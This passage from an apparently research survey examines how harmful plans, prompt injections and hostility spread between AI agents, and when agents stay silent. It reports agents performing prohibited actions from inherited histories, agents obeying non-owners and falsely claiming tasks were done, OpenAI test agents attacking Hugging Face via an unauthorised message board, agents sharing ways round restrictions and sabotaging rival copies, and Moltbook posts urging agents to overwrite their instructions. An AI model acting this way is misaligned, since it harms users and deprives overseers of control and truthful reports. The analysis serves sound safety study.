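Unlike the agents in the chain, an agent that takes over unfinished work may not need another agent to persuade it, because the work is already under way. Wu and colleagues, whose epidemic model separates adoption from exposure, measured adoption in RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated office and technical tasks.

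The tasks included issuing a refund, preserving legal evidence, processing medical data and releasing software. In each task, the agent had four tools. Two let it inspect the situation and revealed why one action was prohibited. The third carried out the prohibited action, and the fourth completed the task safely. A protected log recorded what the agent did, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what it wrote about its intentions.

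Every model faced each task in three forms. In the normal form, it received a legitimate request. In the direct form, a user asked for the harmful action. In the inherited form, the model's history contained the same harmful request, word for word, followed by both inspections and a pending call to the harmful tool. The only new instruction was "Continue". A modified Qwen model with weakened refusals had written these histories.

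| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm on direct request | Harm with inherited plan | Increase over direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (modified) | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The Qwen model in the table is the same modified one that wrote the histories. It complied with 90% of the direct requests, which left little room for an increase, and its 95% rate with an inherited plan is weak evidence about models with their safety training intact. The other three models' rates with an inherited plan ranged from 40% to 85%.

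Each model attempted each task once per form, so some of the differences could be luck. Wu and colleagues checked this by counting the tasks on which a model's behaviour changed between the direct and inherited forms. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed on nine tasks, and each time it did harm only with the inherited plan. If the form made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all nine would go the same way is:

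2 × (1/2)^9 ≈ 0.004

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek. The same calculation gives 0.016 for GLM-5.3, where all seven changes were towards harm, and 0.07 for GLM-5.3-Flash, where seven of eight were. Qwen's two changes towards harm and one away from it are consistent with chance. The researchers didn't adjust these figures for having made several comparisons.

The researchers also tested two models whose providers required the unfinished tool call to be written as ordinary text. A third-party service labelled one of them GPT-5.5, but the researchers couldn't confirm which model the service was running. Of that model's 18 usable pairs of runs, five changed towards harm and none changed away from it. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on one technical format.

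### Why inheriting differs from being asked

Three of the four models were much more likely to do harm when they inherited a plan than when they received the harmful request directly, even though they had already been shown the evidence against the action. A model that inherits a plan can read the original request and the results of completed inspections, which reveal why the action is prohibited. A model that receives the request directly has to find that out for itself.

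The guide is in this position when it inherits the false complaint about the curator. If someone asked it directly to help get her sacked, it would have to decide whether to start. Because the email is already written and addressed, that decision seems to have been made, with only a small step left.

Wu and colleagues suggest several explanations. The agent may assume that somebody approved the plan before the work began. It may produce the most natural next step, as a model trained to continue text might. The genuine inspection results could make the whole plan seem trustworthy, including the part that doesn't follow from them. Or a fully specified tool call could influence the agent more than a prose description of the same action.

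The researchers cut the histories short at about 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. With GLM-5.3-Flash, harm occurred in 5%, 20% and 5% of runs, compared with 40% for the full history. All six harmful runs came from the 22 histories that ended with a complete tool call, and none came from the 38 that broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. The researchers infer that a complete action influences the next agent more than long, unfinished reasoning. But the harmful call came last in every full history, so a call at an early cut was probably one of the harmless inspections. If so, a clean stopping point may matter as much as what the next action is.

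DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm with any of the shortened histories but did harm in 85% of runs with the full one. However, it also never completed a shortened task safely. It ran out of time in 22 of the 60 shortened runs and left the other 38 unresolved. A low harm rate alone can't establish that a model recognised the problem, because an agent that gets stuck also does no harm.

The study can't separate the possible explanations because the inherited form changed everything at once. Wu and colleagues propose testing every combination of the inspections, the plan and the pending action, which would take eight versions of each history, but they haven't run this experiment.

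The histories also appeared as the agent's own earlier work, so the result applies most directly to an agent resuming its own interrupted task and to software that makes the labelling mistake Lin warns about.

The constructed histories may differ from the unsafe plans that agents produce on their own. The test also stopped after one hop, so it didn't measure whether an agent that carries out an inherited plan would pass it on.

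### Reconciling near-immunity with high adoption

Warned agents in one study were almost never infected, while agents in the other carried out a large share of the harmful plans they inherited. The results conflict much less when only unwarned agents are compared. In the chain, the first agent infected 61% of the unwarned agents it met. This falls within the 40% to 95% range in RogueHandoff-20, but the overlap is weak evidence because the 61% combines results for different messages and the two studies use different measures. Still, neither study found that agents in general resist without help.

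The warning also describes a feature that inherited plans lack, which is a request to pass something on. A mind virus has to persuade an agent to copy it, and that request makes it detectable. In RogueHandoff-20, the experimenters' software supplied the history, as a router does in a handoff, so the text didn't have to include a request. An agent that had read the warning and searched the curator's file for one would instead find a letter, an address and an email ready to send. A warning to check who authorised any inherited action might work. Wu and colleagues recommend a check of this kind but haven't tested it.

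The two studies also count different things. When a warned agent carried out an action but refused to pass it on, Papadopoulos and colleagues treated the chain as broken, which is right for measuring the spread of a message. In RogueHandoff-20 the same behaviour would count as harm. Deleting the user's files, for example, harms the user even if the instruction never reaches the next agent.

The choice of models could also explain part of the gap. The two studies shared no model versions, and all 150 attempts to get past the warning targeted Claude Haiku 4.5. An experiment that gave the same models both kinds of content, with and without a suitable warning, would be more conclusive than either study alone. Until then, an operator can reasonably add the warning, since it is easy to include and worked well against messages that ask agents to pass them on, but shouldn't expect it to make handoffs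 safe.

### Private data the final answer doesn't show

Agents can also pass on too much private information while doing what the user asked. Suppose the user tells the historian about a heart condition and asks whether the east tower is a difficult climb. The historian asks the guide about the stairs and includes the diagnosis, although the guide needs to know only that the user wants an easy route. The guide replies that there are 140 steps. The user receives a sensible answer with nothing private in it, but the diagnosis is now in the guide's context and perhaps in the transcript.

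*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks of private data in teams where a coordinator directed other agents. It tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Private data leaked in 27.2% of final answers and in 68.8% of messages between agents.

When a single agent did the whole job, 43.2% of its final answers leaked private data. Teams leaked less often in their final answers, but their leak rate was 68.9% when the researchers also counted messages between agents and shared memory. Teams' final answers may leak less because later agents drop details that earlier ones included, much as the guide's reply about the stairs left out the diagnosis.

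El Yagoubi and colleagues report that checking only the final answers would miss 41.7% of violations. That number is exactly the difference between 68.9% and 27.2%, so it appears to be a share of all runs, not of violations. If so, such a check would miss about 61% of the runs in which something leaked.

A leak between two agents isn't always as serious as a leak to a stranger. If one company runs both agents and deletes the messages afterwards, the diagnosis may never reach another person. The risk is greater if the receiving agent can send email or search the web, or if the software logs messages where many employees can read them. The 68.8% figure measures how often data went where it shouldn't have, not how often anyone was harmed. The five models are also old, and newer ones may leak less.

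Internal messages matter more when several people share the same agents, because what one user tells an agent could reach another user through a message between agents or a shared memory, even if nobody outside the organisation reads it. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this situation because earlier privacy tests had mostly covered a single user or agents with separate owners.

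Topology may affect these leaks too. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues designed a test that places invented personal details in one agent's memory and has an attacker try to extract them over several rounds of conversation. An experimenter can estimate how much of a leak is due to the connections between agents by changing only who can message whom.

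## Observations of running agent groups and incident reports

The experiments so far used a few dozen agents at most, and the researchers decided what each agent would read. Groups outside the laboratory can be thousands of times larger and run for months, and their members do things that nobody planned. But a running system has no comparison group, so researchers usually can't tell what caused an agent's behaviour.

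Similar behaviour is weak evidence that agents have influenced one another, because copies of one model often make the same choice independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the code. In a writing exercise with no set subject, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs couldn't have copied the title from one another, but an observer who kept seeing it on a live network might well have concluded that it was spreading. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

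### Attempts to spread messages on Moltbook

Most of the public evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where agents write the posts and comments and people can only read them. People set up the agents, though, and can tell them what to post. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched an archive of Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026 for messages that spread from agent to agent.

They first removed posts about a digital token called mbc-20, which they describe as a spam campaign. This cut the archive from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million. A search for telltale phrases, such as requests to repost something or to overwrite an agent's instructions, left about 35,000. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to pick out the real attempts to make a message spread, which left about 2,000 posts by about 400 authors. That is 0.3% of the posts searched, and many were repeats of the same few messages.

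To find out whether any message had spread, the researchers looked for posts that shared a link or an unusual name, shared a run of ten words, or had a similar overall meaning. The three methods found essentially the same clusters. In each cluster, one agent or a handful of agents had written most of the posts, and in nearly every case new posts stopped appearing soon after those agents stopped posting.

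The most prominent message asked agents to post in a community called m/askmoltys, to copy the whole invitation at the end of every future post, and to save this rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted in sync, probably controlled by one person, produced most of the copies. Some other agents complied, but they stopped when the seven accounts did, which suggests that they had recruited nobody.

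This is arguably just prompt injection with a large readership. The seven accounts reached their readers directly, and an agent that obeyed might have done the same if it had found the text on a web page. Passing messages between agents matters only at the second hop, when the instruction comes from an agent that the reader may have good reason to trust. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no clear case of that.

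Their one partial exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, whose posts urged agents to spread it to other platforms and to install its software, which replaced the agent's instructions and memory. One agent wrote most of these posts too, but others kept posting for a short time after it slowed down. Fewer than ten of the posts containing the installation command came from other agents. The religion was also popular with people, so some of the agents may have joined because their owners told them to.

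Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that probably no mind virus succeeded on Moltbook, and they call their work a "light study". Their search could find only messages containing an explicit request to spread them. It would also have missed an agent that carried out a harmful action without posting about it.

Leaving out the token posts also removed the most repeated text on the site from a study of repetition, although the choice was sensible if a few operators were responsible. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, counted 356,389 such posts on 9 February, or 96% of everything posted that day. Not every agent that noticed the campaign joined it. Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts that discussed it in ordinary language, and about a third of these were complaints.

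### Few chances for a second hop

Long chains of transmission need agents that talk to one another, and on Moltbook they rarely do. *Form Without Function* (2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Only 40% of posts received any comments, and in 86% of those threads no comment received a reply, so only about 6% of all posts had a comment that was answered. Nine in ten authors never commented in their own threads.

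In the epidemic model, this points to a low d, the number of agents that an infected agent reaches. Moltbook's lack of long chains is therefore weak evidence that its agents resist bad content, since they may have had few chances to catch it from one another. A message could also travel through new posts, as the m/askmoltys invitation was meant to, but the archives record only what agents wrote, not which agents read each post, so nobody can work out what share of a post's readers adopted its message.

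Some commenters may not have read the posts. Half of the first comments arrived within a minute, and comments shared only about 3% of their vocabulary with the post above them. The busiest account still active at the end had performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. That is too fast for a model to read and answer each post, so the account was probably running a script. An archive of "agent behaviour" thus includes accounts that could not have picked up anything from what others wrote.

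Moltbook's agents all fetch the same checklist from the site's server every 30 minutes and follow it. *Form Without Function* compares their behaviour before and after six changes to this file and two related ones. When a new rule limited what agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. After the site told agents not to post merely because some time had passed, the number of posts per day halved. The checklist reaches far more agents than any post, and a change to it could make thousands of them alter their behaviour at once without influencing one another.

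These comparisons also show how hard it is to identify a cause when a change reaches every agent at once. On 14 February, the site banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main community, and the number of such posts there fell by 83%. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so total posting must have dropped by about 80%. Most of the fall in cryptocurrency posts would therefore have occurred even if agents had ignored the ban.

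### Hostile replies on Moltbook

Two studies measured what agents write after something unpleasant. Feng and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to identify conflict, defined as open antagonism towards another agent, in posts and comments from the first month. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, used a classifier to label posts and comments up to 6 May as negative, neutral or positive.

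| Study | What agents replied to | Share of hostile or negative replies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A post with conflict | 13.7% | 3.6% without conflict in the post |
| Feng and colleagues | A first comment with conflict | 25.9% | 11.1% without conflict in the comment |
| Ben chaabane and colleagues | A negative post or comment | 29.7% | 19.6% of all comments |

Ben chaabane and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network tends to calm negativity, because 53.4% of replies to negative items are neutral, a pattern they call neutralisation. But 53.8% of all comments on Moltbook are neutral, so a negative item doesn't make a neutral reply any more likely. Replies to negative items are also negative ten percentage points more often than comments in general, and positive about ten points less often.

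The classifier also measures mood, not harm. Comments warning that a post is a scam would probably count as negative, though an operator would want more of them.

The data in *Form Without Function* also show hostility following hostility, although the paper interprets them differently. Only 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under a toxic post, which the paper takes as a sign that toxicity often comes from the commenter and depends less on the post. Most toxic comments can't have been responses to a toxic post, but 29.8% is still much higher than we would expect if posts had no bearing on comments. Only 3.1% of all posts and comments were toxic, so roughly 3% of toxic comments would then appear under toxic posts. The figure would rise to about 10% if toxic posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as others, which is the ratio Ben chaabane and colleagues found between negative and neutral posts.

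As in the simulated forum, a post's subject might explain part of this, but broad topics don't seem to explain most of it. Political content was toxic 36% of the time but made up only 0.3% of the total, and no other topic was toxic more than 7% of the time. Feng and colleagues call their result contagion, but they can't rule out that a narrower subject, such as a feud over a particular agent, caused both the hostile post and the hostile comments. They also found that most hostile comments got no reply, and that the replies were mostly neutral. An insult on Moltbook may therefore make the thread around it more hostile without starting a long quarrel.

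The size of these effects is uncertain because the archives differ so much. Feng and colleagues had 3.2 million comments up to the end of February, and *Form Without Function* has 6.7 million up to 9 March. Ben chaabane and colleagues had 1.5 million, although their archive runs two months longer. At least one of these archives must be missing most of the comments, and any missing comment could have been a hop in a message's path between agents.

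Discussions on Moltbook score low on toxicity, but toxicity scores miss other kinds of harm. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports an average toxicity of 0.013 for Moltbook, compared with 0.108 for human discussions and 0.035 for discussions among AI personas. *Form Without Function* labels 17.3% of Moltbook's posts and comments manipulative and 7.2% malicious, a category that includes scams and leaks of private data. It labels almost half of the posts and comments about money malicious.

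Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied the site over nine days and found that social engineering (manipulating a target by deception or persuasion) made up 31.9% of attacks, while prompt injection made up 3.7%. They write that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but these percentages show only how common each kind of attack was, not how often it worked. Adversarial posts drew six times as much engagement as ordinary ones, though that engagement could include agents objecting to them.

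Another reason Moltbook is a poor guide to chats between characters is that many of its agents have a persona on their profile, but few seem to play it. Feng and colleagues measured how closely each post matched its author's description, and set a threshold that 5% of random pairings of posts and descriptions would pass. Only 5.8% of real posts and 11% of comments passed it.

### Six agents in a shared chat

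A smaller trial more closely resembles a group chat. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) put six agents on two Discord servers. The agents ran in OpenClaw, the program whose file layout Papadopoulos and colleagues imitated. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an owner and a memory that lasted between conversations, and could edit its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

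Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases. Most concern one agent and one person, such as an agent that obeyed somebody who wasn't its owner. They also report that unsafe practices passed from one agent to another, and that agents shared libellous claims with each other. The castle's characters could spread the false complaint about the curator in a similar way. If the villain repeats the accusation to the guide, and the guide mentions it to the historian, the historian has heard it from a colleague with no obvious motive to lie.

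In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. Another agent would have had little reason to doubt such a report. For example, if one agent tells the next that it has deleted a confidential email, the next may believe it and give people access to the mailbox. A filter wouldn't flag the message, because nothing is wrong with it except that it is false.

The same channels also carried warnings. Shapira and colleagues describe failed attacks, including a prompt injection broadcast to the agents, and an episode in which agents coordinated over suspicious requests. Cutting the links between agents would also have stopped that coordination.

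The researchers wanted to discover what could go wrong, and one example is enough to show a possible failure. But eleven chosen cases can't show how often bad practices pass between agents, or whether the agents on Kimi were more susceptible than those on Claude. People also started most of what the agents did. OpenClaw is supposed to wake each agent every half hour to check for work, but this often failed during the study. When it works and there is nothing to do, the agent returns a fixed reply that the software discards. This is a simple form of abstention, though the agent is declining to start something rather than declining to answer, as the guide would.

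### The message boards used by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an independent investigation in August. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks.

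No operator had intended these agents to work as a group, so no speaking or visibility rules governed their messages to one another. The agents created their own shared transcript on a board, and any agent that found the board could read it.

How the agents found the board is unclear. Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that they already had some unnoticed way to communicate, like the shared networks in the paper's audit of public code, and used it to pass on the board's location. The agents may also have received the same clue in their task materials, found the location on the public web, or thought of the idea independently. Anthropic's 18 identical branch names make the last explanation more believable than it would be for 1,200 people.

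It is equally hard to say why 700 of them joined the attack. If all 700 used the board, about 58% of its participants joined in, but this isn't an adoption rate, because some agents might have attacked without reading any of the others' messages. Agents that used an unauthorised board may also have been more willing to break rules than those that didn't. The messages probably helped, since the agents used the board to share information and coordinate. The experiments with RogueHandoff-20 also make it plausible that an agent would continue an attack that others had begun. To measure how much the messages mattered, investigators would need to compare these agents with similar ones that had the same task but no access to the board.

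In a second case, someone reconstructed the revision history of a public wiki called DSEWiki and found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents had exchanged answers and ways to get round restrictions. Anyone can claim to be an OpenAI system there, so the history isn't proof of who wrote each post, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board.

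A per-message filter could not have covered either board. A check on the tool that agents use to write on other websites could have, but only if it recognised that an ordinary-looking wiki edit was a message to another agent.

### Conflict and false reports

Anthropic recreated in an experiment a conflict it had seen between agents in real use. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs and locked one another's accounts, and some disguised their code as a rival's.

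The hostility here spread through actions. An agent can retaliate because its work keeps disappearing, even if it never reads a hostile message, so a per-message filter would have had nothing to score. Messages often helped to end the conflict. In many of the runs that ended well, agents left notes in the shared files apologising, explaining their instructions and asking for a human to step in. Each model was tested in 120 runs. Runs with Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

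Anthropic also tested whether agents notice that a colleague is unreliable. An agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that any scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy and the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The false reports contained no instructions, so a rule against obeying other agents' commands wouldn't have helped.

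More suspicious agents may be safer from the liar, but they will also ignore a colleague who knows better. In another test, each of four agents held some facts that the others lacked, and the group could choose correctly only if its members believed one another. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was nearly always right.

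*AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the company Emergence AI ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats and found that agents easily team up to get round safety restrictions. Emergence AI develops AI for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in what businesses believe about the risks of agents. Eight simulations is also a small sample, and agents that break the same rule may each have found the same way round it without colluding.

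### Consumer chats with several characters

No public report seems to describe unsafe content passing from one AI character to another in a consumer group chat. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Users see the replies but not the context behind them, so a user insulted by a guide character can't tell whether a villain character's earlier line prompted the insult. Many users would take the insult for good role-play. The operator may have the transcripts and summaries but has little reason to publish them.

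Unlike outside observers, an operator could also create a comparison group in a running product. The software could hide the villain's last message from the guide in a random half of conversations and leave everything else unchanged. This would measure the message's effect with real users and at full scale.

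## Experiments on letting an agent stay silent

An operator can keep the guide from answering the villain's insult by hiding the insult or by not calling on the guide. The guide could also decide to send nothing, but most current group-chat software doesn't give an agent that choice once the router has selected it. Researchers have built agents that can stay silent, mainly to stop them from interrupting people. Their experiments show how well models judge when to speak, and their rules for ties and long pauses also matter for safety.

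### Ways to build silence

The simplest method is the silence token, which makes the model choose in one step between the token and every reply it might give.

Alternatively, the software can prompt each agent to choose between speaking and listening before the agent writes to the group. It can also prompt each agent to score how important its contribution would be, then give the turn to the agent with the highest score or to any agent whose score passes a threshold.

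A developer can instead have a separate model select the next speaker, in which case the other characters' silence isn't abstention.

The timing of an agent's decision to speak affects safety. The agent can withhold a reply for being cruel only if it drafts the reply before deciding, and only if something prompts it to check the draft.

### Three-person role-play

In 2023, Wei and colleagues published MultiLIGHT, a collection of 10,917 role-play conversations. In each one, three people recruited online played characters such as a tavern owner or a talking mouse. They could write at any time, so the transcripts show when each person chose to speak or stay silent.

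The researchers trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters to write either a line or the silence token for each character, then tested whether its choices identified the next speaker. The best silence-token model was right 36.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A model that wrote the next speaker's name followed by the line reached 49.5%. The best result, 54.4%, came from a much smaller model that only named the speaker.

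The training data encouraged too much silence. Each message has one speaker and two silent characters, so it gives one example of speaking and two of silence. A model that always stays silent is therefore right about any one character two-thirds of the time. Wei and colleagues tried discarding some of the silent examples. Their best model came from discarding 90%, which leaves one silent example for every five lines of dialogue. But as they discarded more, the model went from almost always silent to almost never silent, while its ability to identify the speaker barely improved.

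Mistakes by separate characters also add up. The software gets a clear and correct answer only if the right character speaks and the other two stay silent. If each character judged its own turn correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right on only 51% of turns.

The software needed a rule for when all three characters chose silence. In a live chat it can wait for a human, but in this test somebody had always spoken next, so it gave the turn to the character that had assigned the silence token the lowest probability. That rule is reasonable for scoring predictions, but it would be a bad one in the castle. After an ugly message, the turn would go to the character least inclined to hold back, who could well be the villain.

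People who chatted with two AI characters saw no clear benefit from using the trained speaker model instead of picking a speaker at random. Wei and colleagues suggest that in an open-ended conversation, it hardly matters who speaks next as long as the reply makes sense. The choice of speaker would matter more if one character were much more likely than the others to write something harmful.

### Suspects who choose when to talk

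In *Who Speaks Next?* (Nonomura and Mori, 2024), four agents played the characters in a murder-mystery game. Before each turn, every agent formed a private thought, chose to speak or listen, and rated the importance of its contribution from 0 to 9. The turn went to the agent with the highest rating among those that chose to speak, and ties were broken at random. If every agent chose to listen, the previous speaker continued, as in the rules for human conversation that Sacks and his colleagues described.

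The agents didn't share the conversation well. In one published example, a character took five turns in a row to question the others, leaving them no chance to answer. Nonomura and Mori then added a rule that an agent must reply if the last speaker has put a question or request to it. They generated 50 ten-turn conversations with the rule and 50 without it, and had GPT-4 count the remarks that disrupted the discussion. Most conversations with the rule had about one such remark, while the number in those without it ranged from one to eight.

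Having an agent score its own remarks is a weak restraint, because an agent that rates them all highly has no reason to abstain. The duty to answer improves ordinary conversation, but it would let the villain force a response from the guide by phrasing an insult as a question. If the other characters chose to listen after the insult, the villain would keep the turn. Nonomura and Mori didn't test their rules against a character trying to provoke the others. They also used GPT-3.5 to choose between speaking and listening, and a newer model might share turns better.

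### When anyone may speak

Models are poor at predicting who will reply to a message addressed to the whole group. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because the transcript often doesn't contain the answer. When somebody mentions a weekend at Disneyland, anyone may respond, and the person who does might have been there recently or just want to keep the chat going. A model trained on who replied therefore learns coincidental patterns that won't recur.

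They supported this by changing the labels. A version of GPT-3.5 trained to name the next speaker was right on 15.6% of open turns. When they relabelled all open turns "anyone" and retrained the model, its accuracy on those turns was 85.3%. Part of that gain comes from the task being easier, since "anyone" was the correct answer for about half of the balanced data. But accuracy on messages addressed to one person also rose, from 37.8% to 76.5%, so labelling open turns with names had apparently made the model less accurate.

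The agents that Liu and colleagues built decide whether to speak based on their own motivation, scored from 1 to 5. On an open turn, an agent speaks if its best thought passes a threshold. Otherwise, it either makes a quick remark, with a probability the user can set, or stays silent. On someone else's turn, the agent interrupts only if a thought passes a separate threshold.

The software also discourages long silences. After ten seconds without a message, the agents form new thoughts, and each agent's motivation score rises by 2% for every step since it last spoke. The most reserved chatbot had a threshold of 4.09, so a thought rated 3.5 would fall short at first but pass after eight silent steps (3.5 × 1.02⁸ ≈ 4.10). This keeps a casual chat going, but an agent that held back a cutting remark might send a similar one a few minutes later only because it had been quiet.

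Human judges comparing simulated chats preferred these agents 82% of the time over agents that relied on next-speaker prediction. The two groups differed in how they composed messages as well as in when they spoke, so better timing may not fully explain the preference.

### Interruptions and missed turns

An agent can fail by speaking when it should be silent or by staying silent when it should speak. Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026), in *When2Speak*, measured both. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16,000 conversations between an AI assistant and two to six people, with a mark wherever the assistant should say nothing. They then trained other models to make the same decisions and calculated two error rates:

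false interruption rate = wrong replies / all turns that call for silence

missed intervention rate = wrong silences / all turns that call for a reply

Researchers trained some models to output only the decision whether to speak, and others to output either a reply or a silence token. The models that also had to write the reply interrupted on only 0.58% to 0.85% of the turns that called for silence, but they missed 74% to 79% of the turns on which they should have spoken.

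The table shows the results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, converted into errors per 1,000 turns. The conversion assumes that 130 of those turns call for a reply, the same proportion as in the test data.

| Training | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Interruptions per 1,000 turns | Missed replies per 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 73.1% | 12.8% | 636 | 17 |
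| Decision only | 4.4% | 52.1% | 38 | 68 |
| Decision and reply | 0.7% | 76.8% | 6 | 100 |
| Decision only, then reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% | 197 | 24 |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, recovered many of the missed replies. It also produced nearly two interruptions for every reply the conversation called for. Nama and colleagues blame this partly on their training batches, in which half the turns called for speech, compared with 13% in the test. They had to balance the batches because the model quickly learned to say nothing when trained on the natural proportions, much as Wei and colleagues' model had.

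Asking for both the decision and the reply probably increases silence because silence is always the same token, while a reply can begin in hundreds of ways. Suppose a model gives silence a 40% chance and divides the remaining 60% among many openings. If the software takes the most likely output, the agent stays silent even though speaking had a 60% chance overall. Nama and colleagues created the decision-only version partly to reduce this risk.

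A turn counts as "missed" here if the assistant stayed silent where the script called for a reply. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the script and was instructed to bring the assistant in between one and three times. On about 86% of the turns that called for a reply, nobody had addressed the assistant by name, and in some of those cases a person might have been just as happy without a reply.

### Standing in for someone at a meeting

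An agent that attended meetings for an absent person also stayed silent too often. In *Speak for Me*, Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026) replayed the transcripts of 137 staged design meetings and tested the agent at 1,126 points where the real participant had contributed an idea. An agent that relied on the transcript and a briefing said nothing in 51.4% of these cases. In one case, somebody asked the group whether a remote control had lights beneath its buttons. The agent had a relevant point in its briefing but kept quiet because nobody had asked it directly.

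Khan and colleagues then built a system that tracks open questions, each person's position, the points already made and whose turn it is. The share of cases in which the agent stayed silent fell to 2.5%. The agent made the participant's point in time in 52.2% of cases, up from 26.1%, but it also spoke without earning credit in 45.3%, up from 22.5%. Some of those remarks came too late or left something out. Others were reasonable points from the briefing that the real person hadn't made at that moment.

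The system has rules for when an agent should defer to others. If the agent spoke last, it normally stays silent on an open turn, but a direct question overrides this rule. It also defers when another participant's suitability score is more than 0.15 above its own, or when its best available point fits the discussion poorly. On an open turn, it should speak only if it is one of the two most suitable participants.

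After each turn, another component gives the agent feedback for its next decision. It criticizes silence after a direct question as a missed opportunity. This makes sense in a design meeting, but an agent that rightly ignored a harmful question would receive the same criticism.

### A relevant remark can still be harmful

None of these experiments measured how often agents stayed silent when given unsafe messages. The researchers wanted agents to hold back remarks that were irrelevant, repetitive or badly timed, and a harmful remark may be none of these. For example, when the user asked the way to the east tower, the guide told them to try reading the sign for once, which was on topic, prompt and new. Liu and colleagues' eight criteria for speaking include relevance, urgency and originality, but not whether the remark could hurt someone. Khan and colleagues report a "safety/quality" flag,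 but it marks remarks that are off topic or redundant.

Training for relevance could even suppress a useful warning. If the guide worked out that the user and the villain were plotting against the curator, it would have to change the subject to say so.

The training conversations also contained few examples of hostility. Nama and colleagues specified tones ranging from enthusiastic to inquisitive, none of them hostile, and Wei and colleagues left out some unpleasant settings, such as a torture room. Nama and colleagues point to other research on "abstention", but there the word means withholding an answer that the model isn't sure of, and a model that tells a group it doesn't know has still sent a message for the others to read.

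The experiments suggest what would go wrong if a developer trained agents to abstain from unsafe exchanges. Suppose that one turn in 100 is unsafe and the agent wrongly stays silent on 5% of the rest. Over 1,000 turns, it would withhold about 50 harmless replies and prevent at most ten harmful ones. A test would therefore have to count both, because an agent that never spoke would get a perfect score if only prevented harm counted.

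### Four responses to the same message

Suppose the villain writes that the curator lives on Mill Lane, in the house with the green door, and asks the group what time she walks home. The router selects the guide to reply, and the historian will speak after the guide. All the characters read the whole transcript.

| What the guide does | What the historian reads | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that she leaves at six by the east gate | The address, the question and the answer | The historian adds the route she takes |
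| Refuses to help anyone follow her home | The address, the question and the objection | The historian repeats the objection, or argues with it |
| Abstains | The address and the question | The historian answers the question itself |
| Alerts a moderator and sends nothing to the chat | The address and the question, unless someone removes them first | The same as abstention if the moderator is slow |

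Abstaining is clearly better than giving the helpful reply, but a refusal is more useful here because it alerts the user that something is wrong and gives the historian an example to copy. Although the refusal mentions following the curator home again, this is a small drawback when the villain's message is already in the transcript.

If the villain has only insulted the guide, however, there is no request to refuse, and any response risks prolonging the quarrel. Silence is probably the best choice, unless the user needs support.

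An alert goes to someone outside the conversation, so the guide would need a tool to send it, and none of the systems in these experiments provides one. With such a tool, the guide could refuse and also send an alert, so that the user sees an objection while the moderator deals with the address. But the alert would protect the historian only if the software paused the chat or hid the villain's message until the moderator had decided.

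If the system keeps a running summary, the record of an abstention could prompt a later reply. The summary might record that the villain asked when the curator goes home and that nobody answered. Khan and colleagues' system keeps a list of open questions and treats a question to the whole group as a good moment to speak. An agent built that way could treat the unanswered question as a cue to reply.

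### What silence leaves unsolved

Abstention can lower R0, but everyone can still read the villain's message that prompted it. An operator could have the software hold back the last message whenever an agent abstains from answering it. However, agents usually abstain because they have nothing to add, so this would hide many harmless messages. The agent would need separate signals for having nothing to say and for judging the message unsafe, and only the second should trigger the hold.

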